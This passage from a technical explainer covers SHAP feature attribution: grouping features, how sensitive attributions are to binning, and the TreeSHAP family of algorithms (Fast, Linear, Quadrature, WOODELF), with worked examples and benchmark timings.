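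**By original variable.** When one-hot encoding splits a variable into several 0/1 columns, as it did with employment status in the k-means example, the analyst can group those columns so that every hybrid row has exactly one status. This loses very little because hardly anyone wants a separate attribution for each column.

A time-series model that reads 40 sensors once a second for 60 seconds has 2,400 inputs. The analyst can group them by sensor to find out where a problem arose, or by second to find out when. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) combines the two by grouping related variables over stretches of time. Across four applications, it took about 40% less time on average than other time-series SHAP methods with matched evaluation budgets.

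### Grouping before or after the calculation

In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) compared group values with summed attributions on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. They trained a neural network to detect cyberattacks from ten-second windows of readings. Each second has 69 features from 44 sensors and actuators, so the model has 690 inputs.

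Their method, ShaTS, groups these inputs by second, by device or by the six stages of treatment before computing Shapley values. For comparison, they ran KernelSHAP on the 690 separate inputs and added up the results. Both methods used the same 500 background rows. The network detected 21 attacks in the test data, and for each one they checked whether the highest-ranked device or stage was one the attackers had targeted.

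| Correctly identified, out of 21 attacks | Grouped before (ShaTS) | Summed after (KernelSHAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 14 | 6 |
| Treatment stage | 19 | 8 |

ShaTS also gave more concentrated explanations. For an attack on one chemical sensor, it assigned that sensor 91.7% of the total importance, while the summed attributions assigned it 17.8%, slightly less than they assigned another sensor.

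Much of this gap may be sampling error. KernelSHAP had 3,428 coalitions for 690 inputs, about five per input, while Fumagalli and colleagues used about 100 per feature in their comparison of estimators. ShaTS had only 44 device values to estimate and used up to 880 coalitions for each. For the six treatment stages, its allocation rule covers every possible coalition, so there was no coalition sampling error. The experiment shows that grouping first works better on a realistic budget, but it doesn't show that summing accurate attributions for individual inputs would do as badly.

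The attacked device is also an imperfect ground truth, because an attack on one valve can disturb readings elsewhere, and the network may have used those readings. In one such case, ShaTS picked a different valve in the same treatment stage.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues measured time and memory on a workstation with a 16 GB GPU, using 500 to 8,000 coalitions and 10 to 320 background rows. The plant records data every second, so they treated one second per window as the limit for real-time use. ShaTS stayed within the limit in most configurations and always fitted in GPU memory. KernelSHAP exceeded the limit more often and frequently ran out of GPU memory, so it had to use the computer's main memory. It exhausted main memory too with 8,000 coalitions and 320 background rows, a configuration with 2.56 million hybrid rows of 690 numbers each, or about 14 GB at eight bytes per number.

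Another test varied the window from 2 to 60 seconds, with 2,000 coalitions and 40 background rows. ShaTS took almost the same time throughout, because a longer window makes the 44 groups larger without adding new ones. KernelSHAP had to estimate up to 4,140 attributions and soon exceeded one second.

Grouping does not reduce the number of model evaluations when the coalition budget and the background are fixed, so these timings reflect other differences. KernelSHAP fits a much larger regression, and the version tested ran its own calculations on the CPU instead of the GPU. The more general advantage of grouping is that it needs a far smaller coalition budget.

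### Binning and re-encoding

The way a dataset represents a feature can also change its attribution. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a job, have held it for over a year and have no missed payments, and the background is one applicant who meets none of these conditions. If the data combine the first two conditions in a single employment feature, employment and payment history each get 1/2 of the attribution for an approved applicant. Splitting employment into two columns, one for each condition, raises its total to 2/3 and lowers payment history's share to 1/3.

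As in the f = abc example, the two versions of the model make the same decision about every real applicant, and grouping the employment columns gives 1/2 in both. Group values don't depend on how many columns represent a variable if the columns contain the same information and the model makes the same predictions.

Grouping features cannot restore the information that binning discards. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost models on the ACS Income data for Virginia. They then replaced exact ages with age bands, retrained the models and compared the new explanations with the originals.

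Age moved by as much as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. The dataset has only eight features, but a shift this large is possible because one-hot encoding turns the five categorical ones into many columns. When age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Its average importance was lower when it was split into fewer bands.

Merging racial categories had a similar effect. When Hwang, Bell and colleagues kept one category and combined all the others, the average attribution of race fell no matter which category they kept, and race was the top feature for far fewer people. They calculated the attribution of race by adding up the attributions of its one-hot columns, so the way credit was split among those columns may explain part of the change.

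Because they retrained the model each time, some of these shifts reflect real changes in the model. A model trained only on broad age bands can make less use of age. But a company could also choose the bands or categories to make a protected characteristic look unimportant, and Hwang, Bell and colleagues recommend that auditors examine how the data were prepared as well as the model and its explanations.

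## Path-dependent TreeSHAP and its faster versions

A decision tree's prediction depends only on which leaf a row reaches, and the path to each leaf usually tests only a few features. TreeSHAP uses this structure to add up the effects of all coalitions in one pass through each tree. The path-dependent version doesn't need a background dataset, but it computes a different quantity from marginal Shapley values.

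### Training counts in place of background rows

Each node of a trained tree records how many training rows reached it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use these counts to handle absent features. To find the value of a coalition, the algorithm sends the explained row down the tree. At a split on a feature in the coalition, the row takes the branch that matches its value. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches, and the algorithm averages the two results, weighted by the training counts.

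Suppose a tree predicts 1 if two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, both equal 1, and predicts 0 otherwise. Its training data contain four rows with (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1), two with (1, 0), one with (0, 1) and one with (0, 0). The tree splits on x₁ first, which sends six of the eight rows to the branch with x₁ = 1. It then splits those six on x₂, and four reach the leaf that predicts 1.

The explained row is (1, 1). With both features absent, the value is 6/8 × 4/6 = 0.5. Keeping only x₁ gives 4/6 = 0.667, keeping only x₂ gives 6/8 = 0.75, and keeping both gives 1. So x₁ adds 0.167 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, and its attribution is the average, 0.208. The attribution of x₂ is the average of 0.25 and 0.333, which is 0.292.

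### Summing over coalitions at each leaf

To avoid repeating this for every coalition, TreeSHAP works on one leaf at a time. For each feature i on the path to a leaf, let wᵢ be the product of the training proportions at the path's splits on that feature. Let oᵢ be 1 if the explained row passes all those splits and 0 if it fails any of them. The leaf then contributes the following amount to the value of coalition S:

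$$\text{leaf value}\times\prod_{i\in S}o_i\times\prod_{i\notin S}w_i$$

Both products run over the features on the path only, because the others have no effect on this leaf.

The Shapley formula gives equal weight to all coalitions of the same size, so TreeSHAP only needs a running total for each size. The total for coalitions of k features is the coefficient of yᵏ in a polynomial with one factor, wᵢ + oᵢy, for each feature on the path.

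On the way down the tree, the EXTEND step multiplies in the factor for each new feature. At the leaf, the UNWIND step removes one feature's factor, leaving the totals for coalitions without that feature. The feature's attribution from this leaf is the Shapley-weighted sum of those totals, multiplied by oᵢ − wᵢ and by the leaf value. When a path splits on the same feature twice, TreeSHAP also uses UNWIND to replace the old factor with an updated one.

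In the example, only the leaf that predicts 1 matters, and its polynomial is (3/4 + y)(2/3 + y). Taking out the factor for x₁ leaves 2/3 + y, so the totals are 2/3 without x₂ and 1 with it. With two features, the Shapley weights are both 1/2, so the weighted sum is 5/6. Multiplying by 1 − 3/4 gives 0.208 again.

Removing one factor takes time proportional to the number of features on the path, which is at most the tree's depth, D. TreeSHAP does this for each feature on the path, so each leaf takes about D² steps. For T trees with L leaves each, the total is proportional to T × L × D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds, with 100 input features that form about 10³⁰ coalitions.

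### Two trees with the same predictions

If the example tree splits on x₂ first, its predictions stay the same but the training counts at its nodes change. Five of the eight rows have x₂ = 1, and four of those five also have x₁ = 1. The table compares the two trees with the marginal and conditional value functions, computed from the same eight rows.

| Method | Value with x₁ kept | Value with x₂ kept | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
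|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ split first | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ split first | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.1625 | 0.3375 |
| Marginal | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| Conditional | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.183 | 0.317 |

Each tree mixes the two value functions. When the tree splits on x₁ first, the counts at the x₂ split include only rows with x₁ = 1, so keeping x₁ gives the conditional value. The counts at the root include every row, so keeping x₂ gives the marginal value. If the tree splits on x₂ first, keeping x₂ gives the conditional value and keeping x₁ gives the marginal value.

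The discrepancy comes from the dependence between x₁ and x₂. If they were independent, all four methods would agree. More training data would not reduce it, since multiplying all the counts by 1,000 leaves every number in the table unchanged.

The two features keep the same ranking throughout this example, but that isn't guaranteed. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function but have different top-ranked features for a non-negligible share of the data. The trees also have very similar impurity scores, which training algorithms use to choose splits, so neither is an obviously better fit. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair in which the same feature has a positive attribution in one tree and a negative one in the other.

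This is a serious weakness if a lender uses the top features as its reasons for rejecting an applicant, because the reasons could depend on the order of the splits. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge the inconsistency but say the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is efficient. Someone who wants marginal values needs background TreeSHAP instead.

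**A cruder shortcut uses only one feature order.** TreeInterpreter, a Python package, follows the explained row down its path and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. For the tree that splits on x₁ first, it gives x₁ 0.167 and x₂ 0.333. In *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020) tested it on a random forest that predicts how long database queries take. TreeInterpreter took 0.058 seconds per row, compared with 3.44 seconds for TreeSHAP, but the median rank-biased overlap between the two methods' top-three rankings was only 0.61.

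Sharma and colleagues also changed one database setting at a time and checked whether that setting's attribution changed the most. It did 82% of the time with TreeInterpreter and 61% with TreeSHAP. The test covers only one dataset and one model. Using a single order can also produce perverse results. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a tree gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough. Adding 10 points for cough makes the tree split on cough first, and the single-order attribution for cough falls from 40 to 25.

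### Fast TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP can still be slow on large datasets. In *Fast TreeSHAP*, Yang (2021) describes a job at LinkedIn that could take 15 hours on a 100-core server, with 20 million rows and a random forest of 400 trees, up to 12 levels deep. Yang developed two faster algorithms that compute the same path-dependent values.

Version 1 saves work on features whose splits the explained row fails, and it needs no extra memory. For these features oᵢ is 0, so the factor wᵢ + oᵢy is a constant, and the polynomial needs to include only the features whose splits the row passes. If those are half of the features on average, there are half as many factors to take out, each from a polynomial half as long, so the slowest step takes a quarter of the time. The rest of the algorithm speeds up less, and the overall speedup in Yang's tests was usually about 1.5 times.

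At a given leaf, the Shapley-weighted totals depend only on which of the path's features the row passes. Version 2 therefore calculates the totals in advance for all 2ᴰ possible combinations of a path's D features, then looks up the matching totals for each explained row. This reduces the work per row from L × D² to L × D for each tree.

Precomputation takes time, but Yang estimates that it saves time overall when the number of explained rows exceeds 2ᴰ⁺¹/D. That is about 22 rows for trees of depth 6, 205 for depth 10 and 2,341 for depth 14. Memory is the stricter limit, because the table has 2ᴰ entries for each leaf. A complete tree of depth 14 would need 2 GB, though most deep trees have far fewer leaves.

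These are Yang's results for 10,000 rows of census data and random forests of 100 trees, on a single processor core. The memory figures are for the stored table of one tree.

| Maximum depth | TreeSHAP | Version 1 | Version 2 | Memory for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 s | 2.1 s | 1.3 s | 2 KB |
| 8 | 61 s | 44 s | 27 s | 368 KB |
| 12 | 480 s | 334 s | 161 s | 25 MB |
| 16 | 1,806 s | 1,225 s | 828 s | 955 MB |

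At depth 16, building the tables took 269 of version 2's 828 seconds. A company that explains new rows every day with the same model can save the tables and reuse them instead of rebuilding them, which makes version 2 about 3.2 times as fast as TreeSHAP. But saving the tables for all 100 trees could take up to about 95 GB of disk space.

Across all of Yang's tests, the attributions from the three algorithms differed by no more than about 10⁻¹³, so neither version loses accuracy.

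### Linear TreeSHAP and rounding errors

*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also reduces the work per row to L × D, but it doesn't need version 2's large tables. Neighbouring leaves share most of their path, and therefore most of the factors in their polynomials. The algorithm adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a branch and takes out that branch's feature once, instead of separately at each leaf.

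Leaves with different numbers of features have polynomials of different degrees, which can't simply be added. Yu and colleagues multiply the lower-degree ones by 1 + y until the degrees match. Each multiplication has the same effect as adding a feature that never changes the prediction, so the Shapley values stay the same. In tests on two datasets, with trees of depth 2 to 18, Linear TreeSHAP was faster than both versions of Fast TreeSHAP. On one dataset, version 2 needed so much memory at depth 18 that it switched to version 1.

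Linear TreeSHAP stores each polynomial as its values at fixed points instead of as coefficients, so it can multiply two polynomials quickly by multiplying their values at each point. But the Shapley weights apply to coefficients, so the algorithm has to convert back using the inverse of a Vandermonde matrix (a matrix containing the powers of each point).

This conversion magnifies rounding errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports that the matrix's condition number, which indicates how much it can magnify small errors, grows exponentially with tree depth and is above 100,000 at depth 20. In the paper's experiments, Linear TreeSHAP's numerical error was up to 10¹⁵ times that of the paper's own algorithm. Double-precision rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶, so an increase this large could make the error comparable to the attributions.

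Li and colleagues also tried spacing the points evenly around a circle in the complex plane, which gives the matrix a condition number of 1, the lowest possible. The errors were smaller but still grew in deep trees, where some numbers became too close to zero for the computer to represent.

### Shapley values as an integral

TreeGrad-Shap, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, avoids coefficients altogether. It relies on another way of drawing a random feature order. Give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, and add the features in order of arrival. If feature i arrives at time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p, independently of the rest. The Shapley value is therefore

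$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 g_i(p)\,dp$$

where gᵢ(p) is the expected gain from adding feature i when every other feature is present with probability p, known as the participation probability.

For f = abc, with a background of zeros and an explained row of ones, adding a raises the output by 1 if b and c are both present and by 0 otherwise. If b and c are each present independently with probability p, the expected gain is p². Integrating this over p from 0 to 1 gives 1/3, the Shapley value of a.

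The expected gain is just as simple for a leaf of a decision tree:

$$g_i(p)=\text{leaf value}\times(o_i-w_i)\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl[(1-p)\,w_j+p\,o_j\bigr]$$

Each factor in the product is between 0 and 1, so no large terms have to cancel, and rounding errors stay small.

TreeGrad-Shap computes the integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which evaluates a function at a few specific points and takes a weighted average. With n points, it is exact for polynomials of degree 2n − 1 or less. For example, the integral of p² from 0 to 1 is 1/3. A single point at 0.5 gives 0.25, but two equally weighted points at about 0.211 and 0.789 give exactly 1/3.

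For a path with d distinct features, gᵢ(p) has degree at most d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough. Each point requires one pass through the tree. The total work is therefore proportional to L × D, the same as Linear TreeSHAP but without the numerical instability.

### Eight points for every tree

Wettenstein and colleagues published Quadrature-TreeSHAP in May 2026. For ordinary SHAP values, it uses the same formula as TreeGrad-Shap but always evaluates the integral at eight points. The work per row is therefore proportional to the number of nodes in the tree and no longer depends separately on depth.

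Eight Gauss–Legendre points give the exact integral for paths with up to 16 distinct features, which covers every tree of depth 16 or less. For longer paths the result is approximate, but the quadrature converges very quickly for smooth functions. XGBoost also returns SHAP values in single precision, with a relative accuracy of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so smaller errors make no visible difference.

The hardest test used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The model's trees were up to 52 levels deep, with as many as 48 distinct features on a path, so an exact calculation needs 24 points. Six points gave acceptable accuracy, and more than eight brought no practical improvement. A separate comparison covered nine models, including this one, but only ten rows per model. The results never differed from TreeGrad-Shap's by more than 2 × 10⁻¹¹, although TreeGrad-Shap used 26 points for the deepest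 trees.

Eight points would not be enough for every possible tree. If a path has 48 distinct features and the explained row fails the splits on all of them, the integrand is a constant times (1 − p)⁴⁷. Without the constant, the exact integral is 1/48, or 0.02083, but eight points give 0.02044, about 2% too low. Such a leaf affects only the value of the empty coalition, so the error will usually be small compared with the whole model's attributions.

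The original TreeSHAP has worse problems with deep trees. On the Fashion-MNIST models, it became unstable beyond depth 32, and its attributions no longer added up to the correct total. Its polynomials can have very large coefficients that must nearly cancel, which leaves mostly rounding error. Checking the total can reveal this error because TreeSHAP, unlike KernelSHAP, does not force the attributions to add up correctly.

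### Measured speed-ups

Wettenstein and colleagues timed the algorithm on 12 XGBoost models, explaining each model's predictions for 1,000 rows. On a CPU, it was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. On a GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as *GPUTreeShap* (2020), an earlier GPU version of TreeSHAP. The table shows times in seconds for six of the models.

| Model | Depth | TreeSHAP (CPU) | Quadrature (CPU) | GPUTreeShap | Quadrature (GPU) |
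|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, small | 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| House prices, large | 16 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| House prices, sparse | 20 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| Clothing images, small | 6 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Clothing images, large | 16 | 51.8 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| Clothing images, sparse | 52 | 8.3 | 0.78 | – | 0.37 |

The gain on a CPU was smallest for shallow trees, where D² is already small. On all four datasets, the CPU version explained the largest model faster than GPUTreeShap did on a GPU. GPUTreeShap has no result for the deepest trees because it does not support depths above 32.

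Part of the improvement comes from how well the calculation suits the hardware. Every path needs the same arithmetic at the same eight points, so a CPU can process four points with one instruction. A GPU can process 32 values together without first sorting paths by length, a step that GPUTreeShap performs.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP's advantage over TreeGrad-Shap also seems to come from its implementation. When both were written in Python, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast, even on the house-price models, where TreeGrad-Shap needed only three or four points.

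The method also computes SHAP interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two features. On a CPU, it computed them 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP, but on a GPU it was slower than GPUTreeShap for three of the 11 models with results for both.

### Release in XGBoost

According to its release notes (2026), XGBoost replaced its TreeSHAP implementation with Quadrature-TreeSHAP in version 3.3.0, dated 17 June 2026. The change was made for better numerical stability and faster execution, according to XGBoost's announcement of the release (2026). Version 3.4.0, released on 4 August, extended the depth range of the GPU implementation.

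Users don't need to change their code, because the existing option for SHAP values, *pred_contribs=True*, now runs the new algorithm. The Python SHAP library's TreeExplainer calls XGBoost's own implementation for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so upgrading XGBoost speeds those up too.

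## TreeSHAP with a large background dataset

Quadrature-TreeSHAP speeds up only path-dependent explanations. Background TreeSHAP gives exact marginal Shapley values, which don't depend on the order of a tree's splits, but the standard algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of background rows. Analysts have therefore used small background samples, which add sampling error. Newer algorithms count the background rows once instead of rereading them for every explanation, so they can handle millions of rows for trees of moderate depth.

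### One pass for every pair of rows

The standard algorithm compares the explained row with one background row at a time. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees*, describe it as a walk down the tree. If both rows take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows that branch. If they take different branches, it follows both and attaches a condition to each. A hybrid row takes the explained row's branch only if the splitting feature is in the coalition, and the background row's branch only if it is not. If an earlier split has already set a condition on that feature, the algorithm follows only the branch that agrees with it. The conditions at each leaf determine how much of the leaf's value each feature receives.

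TreeSHAP accounts for every coalition in one walk through a tree, so it has no coalition sampling error. But it has to walk through every tree separately for each pair of an explained row and a background row.

Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* explains 2,560 predictions of an XGBoost income model using a background of 30,000 rows, or about 77 million pairs of predictions and background rows. The run took 107 minutes, or 2.5 seconds per prediction. At the same rate per pair, explaining all 2,560 predictions with 200 background rows would take about 43 seconds. Alibi's documentation says that a couple of hundred rows are accurate enough in practice if they cover the whole distribution, but it doesn't measure the error.

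The documentation for TreeExplainer, the tree method in the SHAP library, recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows because running time grows linearly with their number. RAPIDS, a collection of GPU software for data science, suggests starting with the same range.

SHAP's default limit of 100 background rows can also apply to TreeSHAP. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, report that background TreeSHAP uses the first 100 rows of a larger dataset, not the subsample that SHAP's documentation describes. The masker's `max_samples` argument sets the limit.

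Supplying background data also changes which quantity TreeExplainer computes. Since version 0.47, its "auto" setting has run background TreeSHAP if the user provides background data and path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get different attributions from the same model and function if only one supplies background data, even without sampling error.

### Counting the background rows once

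At any one leaf, a background row's effect on the attributions depends only on which splits on the path would send it towards the leaf. A path with three splits allows eight combinations, so even five million background rows fall into at most eight groups. All the rows in a group give the same attributions at that leaf.

Zern and colleagues used this to develop PLTreeSHAP. It sends the background data through each tree once and counts the rows in each group. It then compares every explained row with the groups instead of the individual rows. With n explained rows and m background rows, the work grows with n + m instead of n × m. PLTreeSHAP also handles trees with a linear function at each leaf instead of a constant, an option in the popular boosted-tree library LightGBM.

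The number of groups still matters because the work for each explained row grows as 3ᴰ for trees of depth D. At each split, the branch that the explained row takes gives two cases, since a background row may take the same branch or the other one. The other branch gives only one case, since a hybrid row can reach it only if the background row does. Each extra level therefore triples the number of cases, to 729 at depth 6 and 531,441 at depth 12. PLTreeSHAP has to go through them again for every explained row.

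### Writing a leaf as a Boolean formula

Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, does the exponential part of the computation once per leaf instead of once per explained row. It first records each row's *decision pattern* at a leaf, a string with one digit for each split on the path to that leaf. The digit is 1 if the row passes the split and 0 if it doesn't.

Nadel and Wettenstein illustrate this with a leaf with a value of 4. To reach it, a row needs an age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The explained row has an age of 35, sugar of 60 and cholesterol of 200. The background row has an age of 60, sugar of 80 and cholesterol of 180.

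| Condition on the path | Explained row | Background row | Requirement for a hybrid row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 55 | 1 | 0 | Age present |
| Sugar at least 75 | 0 | 1 | Sugar absent |
| Cholesterol below 210 | 1 | 1 | None |

The patterns are 101 and 011. A hybrid row reaches the leaf if it takes its age from the explained row and its sugar from the background row. Its cholesterol can come from either. WOODELF writes this as 4(age AND NOT sugar). A set of conditions joined by AND is called a *cube* in Boolean logic.

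If both rows had failed the same split, no hybrid row could reach the leaf, and the leaf's contribution would be zero. It is also zero if a path splits on one feature twice and requires that feature to be both present and absent.

### The Shapley values of a cube

In the example, the cube's value is 4 for the coalition {age} and 0 for the other three coalitions of age and sugar. Adding age first raises the value by 4, and adding it after sugar changes nothing, so age's Shapley value is +2. Adding sugar first changes nothing, and adding it after age lowers the value by 4, so sugar's Shapley value is −2. Cholesterol's Shapley value is 0.

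The two values cancel because neither original row reaches this leaf; only a hybrid row with an age of 35 and a sugar level of 80 does. A leaf can therefore affect the attributions without contributing to either prediction.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any cube. Suppose the cube has weight w and requires p features to be present and q to be absent. Then

$$\phi_{\text{present}}=w\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!},\qquad \phi_{\text{absent}}=-w\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

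The first formula applies to each feature that must be present, and the second to each that must be absent. When features are added in random order, a required feature raises the value from 0 to w only if the other p − 1 required features have already been added and none of the q forbidden ones has. The first fraction is the probability of this. A forbidden feature lowers the value from w to 0 only if it is added after all the required features and before the other forbidden ones, and the second fraction is the probability of that.

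In the example, p and q are both 1, so the formulas give 4 × 1/2 = 2 and −4 × 1/2 = −2. For f = abc, with three required features and none forbidden, they give each feature 1/3, as before. WOODELF can therefore calculate a cube's attributions without listing coalitions.

### Averaging over all the background rows

With a large background dataset, TreeSHAP needs only the number of rows with each decision pattern. Suppose the background in the example has 1,000 rows. The explained row fails the sugar split, so only background rows that pass it matter. The table gives invented counts of these rows by pattern, along with each pattern's attributions for the explained row.

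| Background pattern | Rows | Age | Sugar | Cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 100 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| 011 | 300 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 111 | 200 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| The other four | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 1,000 | 0.67 | −1.73 | 0.27 |

The averages add up to −0.8, which is correct because the explained row does not reach the leaf, while 200 of the 1,000 background rows do, making the leaf's average contribution across the background 0.8. Five million background rows in the same proportions would give the same answer and, once counted, require no more arithmetic.

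Every explained row with the pattern 101 gets these same averages from this leaf. WOODELF therefore calculates them in advance for all eight possible patterns of the explained row. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Send the background data through the tree and count the patterns at each leaf.
2. Use the cube formula to calculate the attributions for each pair of patterns.
3. Average them using the counts, which leaves one set of attributions for each pattern of the explained row.
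4. Find each explained row's pattern at every leaf, look up the attributions and add them up over all leaves and trees.

Only the first step depends on the number of background rows, and only the last depends on the number of explained rows. The middle two take time proportional to 3ᴰ × D per leaf, because each split allows four combinations of digits and only the one with two zeros can be ignored. But they run only once per leaf, and a tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, while a large job may have millions of explained rows.

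**WOODELF can also compute path-dependent values.** To do this, it estimates each pattern's frequency by multiplying the training proportions at the splits instead of counting background rows. In the earlier tree that splits on x₁ first, pattern 01 gets a frequency of 1/4 × 2/3, or 0.167, although only one background row in eight has it. Pattern 00 gets 0.083 instead of 0.125. The attribution of x₁ is the frequency of 01 plus half the frequency of 00. This is 0.208 with the products and 0.1875 with the true counts, which match the path-dependent and marginal values from the previous section.

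### Measured times

Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on two large datasets, using 100 trees of depth 6. The IEEE-CIS fraud dataset has 397 features and 590,540 card transactions, divided between background and explained rows. The KDD Cup 1999 network intrusion dataset has 127 features, with 4.9 million background rows and 3.0 million explained rows, or about 15 trillion pairs of background and explained rows. Asterisks mark estimated times.

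| Method | Fraud data | Network data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library, CPU | 10 days* | 8 years* |
| GPUTreeShap, GPU | 14 hours* | 3 months* |
| PLTreeSHAP, CPU | 245 s | 44 min |
| WOODELF, CPU | 12 s | 162 s |
| WOODELF, GPU | 10 s | 16 s |

On the network data, WOODELF was 16 times as fast as PLTreeSHAP when both ran on a CPU, and 165 times as fast when WOODELF ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and PLTreeSHAP stayed on a CPU. The second figure therefore includes the advantage of the GPU. PLTreeSHAP does not support XGBoost, so Nadel and Wettenstein ran it on a LightGBM model with the same number of trees and maximum depth.

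They measured the PLTreeSHAP times directly but extrapolated those for the SHAP library and GPUTreeShap from runs with 100 background rows. Runs with 10, 20 and 50 rows confirmed that the SHAP library's time grows linearly. The estimates for the fraud data may still be about four times too high. The paper lists 118,108 background rows and 472,432 explained rows, but scaling up the measured three minutes gives ten days only if the background has 472,432 rows, and about two and a half days if it has 118,108.

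In measured runs on the network data, the SHAP library took 90 minutes with only 100 background rows, while WOODELF took less than three minutes with all 4.9 million. Subsampling the background for the SHAP library was therefore both slower and less accurate than running WOODELF on the full background.

As a check, Nadel and Wettenstein explained 1,000 fraud rows with both programs, using the same 80 background rows. No attribution differed by more than 0.00001.

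### Deep trees

The computation needed for preprocessing rises steeply with tree depth. XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, but LightGBM sets no limit by default, and random forests often have very deep trees. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) cites a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13, and puts the practical depth limit for WOODELF and PLTreeSHAP at about 12.

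Their extension, WOODELF-HD, replaces the factor 3ᴰ with 2ᴰ. At depth 15, this reduces the factor from 14.3 million to 32,768, although the new method does somewhat more work for each case.

WOODELF-HD saves computation when both rows pass a split. The splitting feature can then be present or absent, so the contribution is the sum of the contributions from those two cases. WOODELF-HD adds these two values instead of calculating the total separately.

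Suppose a path has one split, its leaf has a value of 1, and 30% of background rows pass the split. The feature contributes +1 when it must be present and −1 when it must be absent. An explained row that fails the split gets −1 × 0.3 = −0.3. For an explained row that passes, the direct calculation adds +1 × 0.7 for the background rows that fail and (1 − 1) × 0.3 for those that pass. WOODELF-HD gets the same total of 0.7 by adding +1 for the entire background to the −0.3 it has already calculated. On longer paths, each of these multiplications becomes a smaller problem of the same kind, so each level creates two subproblems instead of three.

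Two other changes save memory. WOODELF-HD processes one leaf at a time instead of storing the tables for a whole tree. It also combines all the splits on the same feature into one digit, so a path of depth 15 that tests only ten features has 1,024 patterns instead of 32,768.

Wettenstein and colleagues tested the methods on the fraud data, with 472,432 background rows and 118,108 rows to explain. They used LightGBM models of 100 trees, with up to 2,024 leaves per tree, on a machine with 50 GB of memory. Asterisks again mark estimates.

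| Maximum depth | SHAP library | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD, CPU | WOODELF-HD, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days* | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s | 18 s |
| 9 | 61 days* | 39 min | 84 s | 47 s | 44 s |
| 12 | 97 days* | 3.8 hours | 58 min | 104 s | 99 s |
| 15 | 134 days* | 12.8 hours* | 36 hours* | 285 s | 171 s |
| 18 | 173 days* | out of memory | out of memory | 24 min | 4.6 min |
| 21 | 209 days* | out of memory | out of memory | 3 hours | 12 min |

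At depth 12, WOODELF-HD was 33 times as fast as the best earlier method. The paper's 162-fold speedup at depth 15 is less certain because the PLTreeSHAP time used for comparison was extrapolated from a single tree. The SHAP library's times come from runs with ten background rows.

The SHAP library's running time grows much more slowly with tree depth, but it is also proportional to the number of explained rows times the number of background rows, which makes the library impractical here at any depth. WOODELF-HD completed the job at depth 21, the deepest tested, but its CPU time rose about sevenfold between depths 18 and 21. Interaction values need more memory, and WOODELF-HD ran out of memory computing them at depth 21, even with only 10,000 explained rows.

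Nobody has found an algorithm whose time grows with n + m and only polynomially with depth, or proved that none exists. The WOODELF Python package now uses WOODELF-HD by default, so users don't have to choose between the two versions.

### Using the whole training set

Analysts have little reason to subsample the background for tree models within these limits. With the full background, TreeSHAP computes attributions under the marginal value function, with no error from sampling coalitions or background rows. To compare predictions with those for a particular group, such as accepted loan applicants, analysts can use every member of that group as the background.

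The gain in accuracy depends on how much the attributions vary between background rows. In the invented example, sugar's single-row attributions have a standard deviation of 1.4. For a large background with the same proportions, a random sample of 100 rows would estimate sugar's average attribution of −1.73 with a standard error of 0.14.

Neither WOODELF paper measures the error from a 100-row background on real data. The best available evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues' decision tree, where using 100 random rows changed the top three features in 6% of explanations, or about 540 applicants. They used KernelSHAP but evaluated every coalition, so background TreeSHAP should give the same attributions for the same rows.

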